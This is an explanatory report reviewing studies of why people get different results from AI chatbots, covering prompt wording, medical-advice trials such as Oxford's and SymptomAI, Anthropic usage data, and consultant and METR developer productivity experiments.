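A user's fluency in English can affect the quality of a chatbot's English responses. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), prompts that were poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weakness. Someone who uses a chatbot to improve emails in a second language could therefore get worse emails than a native speaker would, even if the facts were correct.

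### Do expert words get expert answers?

In *LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* (Modern Descartes, 2025), a programmer argued that small differences in vocabulary explain why some developers praise AI and others find it useless. A shibboleth is a word or habit of speech that identifies someone as a member of a group. LLMs learn from text by both beginners and experts, so a question phrased like an expert's might lead the model to write as experts do.

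In the programmer's first example, the question "what can cause runny nose" got cautious general advice, while "runny nose differential diagnosis" got the detailed list the programmer wanted. The other examples came from building an app. The programmer had long experience with the part that stores data, could ask for changes in exact technical terms, and got good code. The programmer was a beginner with the visible part, asked vaguely, and got tangled, useless code.

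These examples don't isolate the effect of vocabulary. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a symptom, so an expert who uses the phrase is also asking for a particular kind of answer. The technical instructions included more detail about what to build, and any capable assistant, human or not, would do better with that extra information.

The experiments support parts of the argument. *Lost in Translation* shows that a model's writing can resemble the user's, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models could be less accurate when the user seemed poorly educated. But users who seemed highly educated didn't reliably get more accurate answers than users with no description. Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't seem to help much either. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports three runs in which instructions written for a particular profession changed accuracy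 on 280 questions by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points.

None of these experiments tests the argument directly. To do that, researchers would have to write each request in everyday and specialist language, with the same information in both versions, and see which got more correct answers. They would also need many questions, since Faghih and colleagues found that almost any rewording changes some answers.

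If the effect is real, it could divide users for years, because learning a field's vocabulary takes a long time. But expertise would also make people better at finding errors. The programmer realised how buggy the app's early code was only after learning more about that kind of programming.

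## How people put their questions: a medical trial and usage records

The writer of a test question for a model chooses which facts to include. Ordinary users have to decide this themselves, often without knowing which facts matter. In autumn 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much this reduces accuracy by giving members of the public a medical problem and a chatbot to help them solve it.

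### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose the care they needed on a five-step scale from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

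The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out the important facts.

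Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and had to consult it at least once per scenario. People in the fourth group, the control, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

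Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of the scenarios without involving a participant. This let them see how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
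| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The model that scored lowest on its own scored highest in conversation, but the differences between the models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct (odds of one to two), about 47% of the control group's answers would be.

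The four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a perfect description of the symptoms would often have led to the wrong advice about where to go.

### Where the right answers got lost

The three models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The success rate therefore fell by about 28% between the full-scenario tests and the conversations, then by about half between the conversations and the final answers.

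If better questions had removed the first loss completely, but participants had still used only half of the right suggestions in their final answers, about 48% of those answers would have been correct. That is roughly the control group's result with search engines. The way people put their questions therefore explains a substantial part of the poor result, but less of it than their failure to use the right suggestions.

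The second loss occurred because participants had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Seven mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Each of these details could have pointed to gallstones, but a person who doesn't suspect gallstones has no particular reason to mention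 them.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the participants' descriptions. In two conversations, the chatbot gave correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a minor detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". Another chatbot gave a participant part of an American phone number and then told them to call Australia's emergency line.

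Two participants described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages and got opposite advice. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding.

If those two people had compared their experiences, they would probably have said that they asked the same question, but their messages would have given a doctor different evidence. One message left out how the headache began, which a doctor would have asked about. We can't be sure that the missing detail caused the bad advice, because each person asked only once and GPT-4o might have answered either message differently on another try.

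Some participants handled the chatbots well. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to a correct conclusion. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. One participant withheld a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

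People who used GPT-4o were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, but more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so participants would not have learned from the consequences that an answer was wrong.

The participants weren't really ill, which also makes it hard to know how far the results apply outside the trial. They earned £2.25 each, and someone with a real headache has much more reason to keep asking. A real patient can also notice symptoms that no script mentions. On the other hand, the participants had a written account of their symptoms, and they weren't in pain or frightened.

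Researchers can't avoid these problems by using a model to play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

### Newer models and real symptoms

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and no repeat with current models seems to have appeared yet. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is testing whether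 a more structured chatbot can fix the two problems from the Oxford trial, incomplete descriptions and misunderstood advice. It was still recruiting in summer 2026.

Google has run a much larger experiment with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots with different instructions. One let users decide what to mention, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, which were either taken from a standard list that doctors learn in training or chosen by the model. Breda and colleagues then checked whether each chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one that the user reported getting from a clinician.

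The four chatbots that questioned users were right about three-quarters of the time, on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. If that is a relative difference, the user-led chatbot was right about 59% of the time, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. Because people were assigned to chatbots at random, the gap can't be due to one group being better at describing symptoms. It is a good estimate of how much accuracy ordinary people lose when a chatbot doesn't ask them for missing facts.

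The chatbots that generated their own questions did about as well as those given the doctors' list, with no statistically significant difference. The models could apparently generate the right questions, but didn't do so reliably unless instructed to.

The user-led chatbot in this experiment ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old and fairly small model. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists rather than what users concluded from them, so the experiment covers only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial.

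In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models ask for missing facts. In July 2026, they sent vague opening messages from four invented patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One message read "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." In later messages, this patient reveals that they take insulin for diabetes, have skipped a dose and are breathing strangely, which suggests a dangerous complication.

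In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One reply suggested toast, rice and bananas for the vomiting patient. None of the three models asked that patient about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

When the models were given a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of their 12 replies started with home care. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. The models were more careful when a message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with questions and emergency warnings.

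These were single runs of four cases, so the counts are only a rough guide. Most first replies contained several useful questions alongside the advice, and when the patient mentioned a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models warned against it eight times out of nine. A patient who read the whole reply and answered every question might have got good advice, while another who stopped after the first few lines might have been told by the same model to eat toast. The two could then give very different accounts of the chatbot even if they had worded their questions the same way.

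Newer models still depend heavily on complete information. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities a doctor draws up early in a case. One researcher said the models had trouble "when there isn't much information", which is usual when a patient sends a first message.

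### Does it help to know medicine?

If the main difficulty is knowing which facts to mention, trained people should get more from the same chatbots. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on a trial of 68 students, half of whom had an LLM. Those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others.

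In Oxford, by contrast, people with chatbots did worse than people without them. Medical training probably helped the students describe their cases and recognise a good suggestion. Their cases were also much harder. In the first, on a rare disease of the blood vessels, none of the students without an LLM found the right answer, while 85.3% of those with one did. The Oxford scenarios described common conditions, which people can often identify with a search engine, so a chatbot had less to add. We can't tell how much of the contrast is due to training rather than the difficulty of the cases.

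Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a third group of users, 34 students and university employees who entered 212 health questions and the chatbots' replies in a competition. About 76% of the replies were accurate, though some of the models were as old as those in Oxford or older. That is far higher than the score of Oxford's users, but it measures the chatbots' replies rather than what people concluded from them. The closest figures from Oxford are the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a chatbot named a relevant condition, which are only slightly lower.

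### Do users improve with practice?

People may learn to ask better questions by using chatbots for a long time. Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of this in a sample of one million conversations and requests from a single week in February. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else.

Researchers can't ask a million people whether they got what they wanted, so Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. By this measure, long-time users succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer ones.

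Some of that difference could come from the tasks. Newer users were more likely to ask for things like haikus and sports scores, and long-time users to bring AI research or revisions to a manuscript. To separate the effect of experience from that of the task, Anthropic used a statistical model of roughly this form:

success = typical rate for this task + b × (1 if a long-time user, otherwise 0) + error

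The first term gives a separate success rate to each narrow kind of task, such as the financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and b is the advantage that long-time users have over newer ones on the same kind of task. This adjustment reduced the advantage from five points to about three, so roughly two of the five points came from differences in what people asked for.

When Anthropic also adjusted for the model people used, their country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, long-time users' advantage rose to about four points. This can happen when long-time users are more often in situations where success is less common, because the simpler comparison then hides some of their advantage.

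Anthropic's summary of the same report gives a larger number, "a 10% higher success rate" for long-time users. This is probably the same five-point difference expressed as a relative increase. If newer users succeeded 50% of the time, five points more would be a 10% increase, while the adjusted differences of three and four points would be increases of 6% and 8%. According to the summary, the choice of tasks and other factors don't explain the association. That is true of most of it, but the 10% seems to be the figure before adjusting for those factors.

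Another difficulty is that Claude, as the judge, can tell whether the user seemed satisfied, but not whether the code ran the next day or whether a confident answer was wrong. The comparison between users would still be fair if Claude overrated every conversation equally. But its ratings may favor experienced users, who may state their goals more clearly, making it easier to tell when those goals have been met. They may also end conversations in a way that looks more like success.

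### Learning, early adopters and survivors

The remaining four points have at least three possible explanations. Long-time users may have learned to work with Claude, they may have been more capable from the start, or the people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

The way long-time users work with Claude fits the first explanation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, they were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply hand Claude an instruction, and more likely to go back and forth with it to improve a result. People may pick up this habit after disappointing first answers, and it would have helped the Oxford participants who never got beyond an incomplete description.

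But people who signed up early, many of whom were probably programmers or other technical people, may have worked this way from the beginning. For each additional year someone had used Claude, their prompts also took almost one more year of schooling to understand. Since a year of chatting doesn't give anyone a year of education, practice is unlikely to explain this difference.

Even if nobody learns anything, long-time users could have a higher average success rate than newcomers because less successful users are more likely to quit. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 80% of the first group but only 35% of the second still use the chatbot after six months, the remaining users average about 74%, four points more than the newcomers.

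People also keep using chatbots for reasons other than satisfaction. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used LLMs. Many distrusted the models and thought relying on them was bad for their skills, but continued because they were afraid of falling behind. When a model failed, they changed their prompts, checked its work more closely or stopped giving it certain tasks, and then found a reason to keep using it until the next failure.

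People like these would weaken the effect of users leaving, because they stay whether or not their results are good. Their accounts also describe learning which requests fail. A student who stops asking for references because the model invents them will have more successful conversations, even if their prompts are no better. In Anthropic's data, this would look partly like a change of task and partly like skill.

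Anthropic expects more data to help it separate the three explanations. Until then, four points is best seen as a rough upper limit on how much six months' practice raises the average success rate that Claude reports, unless the judging or the choice of harder requests hides some of the benefit.

### What users believe about prompting

People can learn a skill quickly only if they can tell what works. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbot users mostly can't. It reports interviews with 20 students who used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but not Copilot. Their version ran on GPT-4, an older model.

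Almost every student had a method for writing prompts, and the methods contradicted one another. Some gave as much detail as possible because they thought a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others divided a task into several short prompts because they thought the chatbot misses details in long ones. Some wrote brief, direct prompts, some started with a broad question and refined it, and some wrote as they would to a person because they thought the chatbot responded like one.

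The students had worked out their methods by trial and error, or got them from friends and social media. None mentioned advice from chatbot companies. One student had repeatedly searched for ready-made prompts and believed it was better to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before giving it a paper to read. This trick made little difference in the tests of instructions for particular professions.

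Trial and error is a poor way to learn which wordings help when answers vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot gets a type of question right half the time, however the user words it. After a wrong answer, the user adds a useless phrase and tries again. A user who does this three times has a one in eight chance of seeing the phrase "work" every time. Among thousands of users, hundreds would become convinced that it helps, and some would recommend it online. Others would see it fail all three times and conclude that it was useless.

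The students' beliefs made this kind of mistake more likely. Many thought Copilot would give the same answer to a repeated question as long as its sources hadn't changed. Someone who believes this will naturally credit the new wording when a second attempt goes better.

Seymour and colleagues also noticed that students often blamed themselves when Copilot didn't find what they wanted, thinking that a more specific or careful prompt would have worked. Two users who get the same wrong answer could therefore form different opinions of the chatbot's accuracy, because one who blames the prompt may not count the answer as the chatbot's error. Satisfied users who say that critics can't write prompts may partly be explaining away their own bad results.

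Twenty students at one London university, seventeen of them women and most of them young, are too small and narrow a sample to show how common any of these beliefs is. But these students had similar educations and still disagreed about whether a good prompt is long or short, so practice is unlikely to lead everyone to the same effective method.

### Could skill create two camps?

A difference of four percentage points is far too small to explain why users report opposite experiences. Suppose newer users succeed in 70% of their conversations and long-time users in 74%. Someone would have to score about 2,000 conversations from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If individual success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages of two equal-sized groups would have to be 20 points apart before a graph of all users' success rates showed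 two peaks.

The gap could be much larger in the Oxford trial. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations overall. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and 14 began with enough information. If the chatbots did as well in conversations like those as they did when tested without users, they must have named a relevant condition in only about 46% of the rest. The failure rate would then be 5% for people who gave enough information at the start and 54% for everyone else. The real gap is probably smaller, since a full description doesn't guarantee a good conversation. A sample of 30 also gives only a rough idea of how many people leave things out.

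These figures are so much larger than Anthropic's partly because the two studies make different comparisons. Bean and colleagues compared ordinary people with an ideal user who passes on every fact a doctor wrote down, while Anthropic compared two groups of ordinary people, both of which leave things out. Anthropic's six-month cutoff for experience is also a crude measure of skill. An expert ChatGPT user who switched to Claude in January counts as new, and someone who signed up a year ago but used it twice counts as experienced.

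The tasks differed as well. Leaving out a symptom can make a diagnosis impossible, but most people can ask clearly for a haiku or a sports score. If skill raised success by 20 points in a fifth of conversations and made no difference in the rest, the average benefit would be four points. Someone who mostly asks questions where skill matters would notice a much bigger effect than Anthropic's average suggests.

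Claude probably also misses some of the failures that were most common in the Oxford trial, because a transcript doesn't show what the user left out. Advice to lie down in a dark room might look reasonable for a bad headache, and Claude could easily mark such a conversation as a success.

A person who forgets to mention a decisive fact usually doesn't know that it was decisive, so the resulting error may never affect their opinion of the chatbot. The GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial recommended LLMs despite poor results. Incomplete questions can therefore make one person's answers much less accurate than another's without making that person critical of the chatbot. Criticism is more likely in work where failures are obvious, such as programming, because a program that doesn't meet an unstated requirement soon causes trouble.

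Differences in how people describe their problems would cause a lasting gap in accuracy between users only if the same people kept leaving out important facts. Each Oxford participant worked on at most two scenarios, so we can't tell from the trial whether some people are consistently bad at describing problems. Much of the skill may be knowledge of the subject. A nurse who describes a headache perfectly may still leave the decisive fact out of a question about tax. The nurse would then get good answers about medicine and bad ones about tax, and would judge the chatbot mainly by whichever subject came up more often.

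## Which tasks people bring: experiments on real work

In 2023, researchers gave hundreds of management consultants the same model and one of two assignments. The model improved the consultants' work on the first assignment but made their answers to the second less accurate. The popular name for this uneven capability, the "jagged frontier", comes from that experiment.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

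*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed a new shoe, and the rest advised an imaginary company on its brands. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

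The shoe assignment had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the parts and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained the most, but the stronger half gained too.

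For the brand assignment, consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to say which brand had the most potential for growth. Details in the notes changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers designed the assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the data.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
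|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training improved results on the shoe assignment, but consultants who received it did worse on the brand assignment than those who had GPT-4 without the training. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so the training may not have done any harm. But it didn't help the consultants on a task that the model handled badly, which counts against the idea that critics only need to learn how to prompt.

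The graders who scored coherence didn't know the right answer. They gave wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 about 7 and correct ones written without it about 6. A consultant who judged GPT-4 by how convincing its arguments were would have had no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment can't show how often such tasks come up in a consultant's normal week. The model is also more than three years old, and a current one might well pick up the details in the notes. But many consultants relied on GPT-4 where it was wrong, even though they did this kind of work for a living.

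### Slower, but feeling faster

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tested how AI affects programmers' work on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

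Each developer listed jobs that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they were free to work without it. They completed 246 jobs, which took an average of two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

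Fixing the list of jobs in advance made the comparison fairer. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those numbers without getting more work done. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

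Jobs took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the jobs in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, that would mean expecting it to take 76 minutes, spending 119, and estimating afterward that it had taken 80. Experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

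The developers misjudged the effect of AI, though they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the jobs actually took.

One possible reason is that working with AI took less effort, as some of the developers reported, which may have made the time feel shorter. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

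The trial measured time rather than accuracy, but it gives some idea of how many errors the developers noticed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Developers can reject code for reasons other than mistakes, such as style. Still, they believed the AI had made them faster despite rejecting most of its suggestions, so a favourable opinion of AI doesn't show that a person rarely sees it fail.

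The developers' tasks probably contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on jobs they knew well. They also reported that it did worse in large, complicated projects and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. Lack of practice is a less likely cause, because developers who had already used Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues noted that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A programmer building a first app that spring could have found the same tools very helpful.

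### The people and tasks missing from the second trial

In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results alongside those of the first trial:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
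| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer results suggest that AI saved time, but their intervals include zero. METR also considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest savings were often missing.

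Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

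Suppose a developer has 100 jobs of equal length. AI cuts the time by 60% for 40 of them and by 5% for the others, so it would save 27% overall. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 jobs out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 13%.

Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a job had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR thinks that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

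An outside analyst looked for differences between tasks and between developers in METR's published data. The speedup from AI was about 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%. The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that the missing ones resembled the best results in it, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

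These figures are rough. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and didn't calculate how uncertain the results were. Still, they suggest that developers could partly predict where AI would help. The differences between developers in the trial also seem modest compared with those in what people say about AI online, perhaps because the keenest users chose not to take part.

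People who describe their experience of AI in public have also chosen which tasks to use it for, usually without saying so. The developer with 100 jobs might use AI only for the 40 that suit it and truthfully say that it cuts the time by more than half. A colleague whose jobs are all like the other 60 would say that it makes hardly any difference. They would be describing the same model, but neither account would match the 13% from the trial.

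The same can happen with accuracy. An employee whose manager insists on AI for everything will keep running into failures that a colleague with more freedom has learned to avoid, and the colleague may come to think the same model is nearly always right.

### What workers say AI is worth

In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with a median answer between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

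The speedup from AI can differ from the value it adds because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of ten. If the display isn't very important to the project, the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it, so counting the other nine hours as a saving exaggerates what AI has contributed.

METR gave several reasons for treating even the value figures with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

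METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the developers who felt faster but worked more slowly, an explanation METR weakly favours. The staff may also have had different tasks.

The benefits varied even within METR. In a separate analysis of seven technical staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the tool had cut the time their AI-assisted tasks took by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. Some of that difference may be due to how many agents each person ran at once. The estimates cover only tasks they had chosen to do with Claude Code, and METR regards them as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the tool made them.

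AI can also save one person time while making more work for another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These data don't prove that AI caused the extra problems. If it did, a developer who writes code with AI and the colleague who reviews it could form opposite opinions of the same output.

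### Predicting one answer from another

To choose suitable tasks, people have to guess what a model can do from the answers they have already seen. Such guesses are usually right about other people. For example, someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses about LLMs, and how often those guesses are wrong, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

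Vafa and colleagues asked participants in an online survey how likely an LLM was to answer a particular question correctly. Participants then saw how the LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of test, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, seeing an LLM correctly answer a question about a television comedy didn't change how good they thought it was at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen.

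According to that model, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right one. This difference could be especially large for easy questions. In one example, people who saw an LLM correctly answer a basic question about colours were unlikely to change their expectations of it on a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to do so if they saw it get the colour question wrong.

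That may help explain the reactions to the car-wash question. A person who sees a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything difficult. This would be a reasonable conclusion about a human adviser, but a model that fails this question may still be excellent at programming.

People can also expect too much after a good answer, and a more capable model can make this worse. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it nothing else. The second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus, and its user assumes it can do all three. If the second user asks equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while the first user will see no errors.

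To find out whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight LLMs. They scored each expectation with the formula

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the person gives to the answer being correct, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is high when people correctly predict which answers will be right and which will be wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers matter. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits someone who would use it only if they were at least 99% sure it was right.

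GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models. At the 50% threshold, it matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored between 0.466 and 0.528. At the 99% threshold, it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. GPT-4's ability to answer more questions had apparently made people too confident about the ones it would get wrong.

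The differences at the 99% threshold are very small, and the expectations came from a model of people's beliefs rather than directly from users. Participants saw only one answer at a time, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day sees thousands and can learn from them. All eight LLMs are now old. The experiment supports the claim that people draw the wrong conclusions from single answers more strongly than the claim that today's best models are the most misleading.

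### Has the frontier become smoother?

Models can now do far more than GPT-4 could in 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are quickly getting better at work that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says the gains continue on tasks whose answers software can check, as Karpathy's argument would predict. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them mainly in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up in the same way.

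METR's update also included work that depends on judgement, and models did worse on it. In two examples from Newsroom America, models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Success rates also vary widely within technical work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported some of the results from OpenAI's November follow-up. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed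 at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model.

The September and November results can both be true. An agent may complete a job that takes several days when a person has defined it clearly and steps in to help, yet fail at a shorter one when left alone. A researcher who mostly uses agents to check training runs will see them fail at about one task in five, while a colleague who gives them complex inference code will see them fail at three in four. Both work for the company that makes the agents, so neither is likely to be using an outdated free version.

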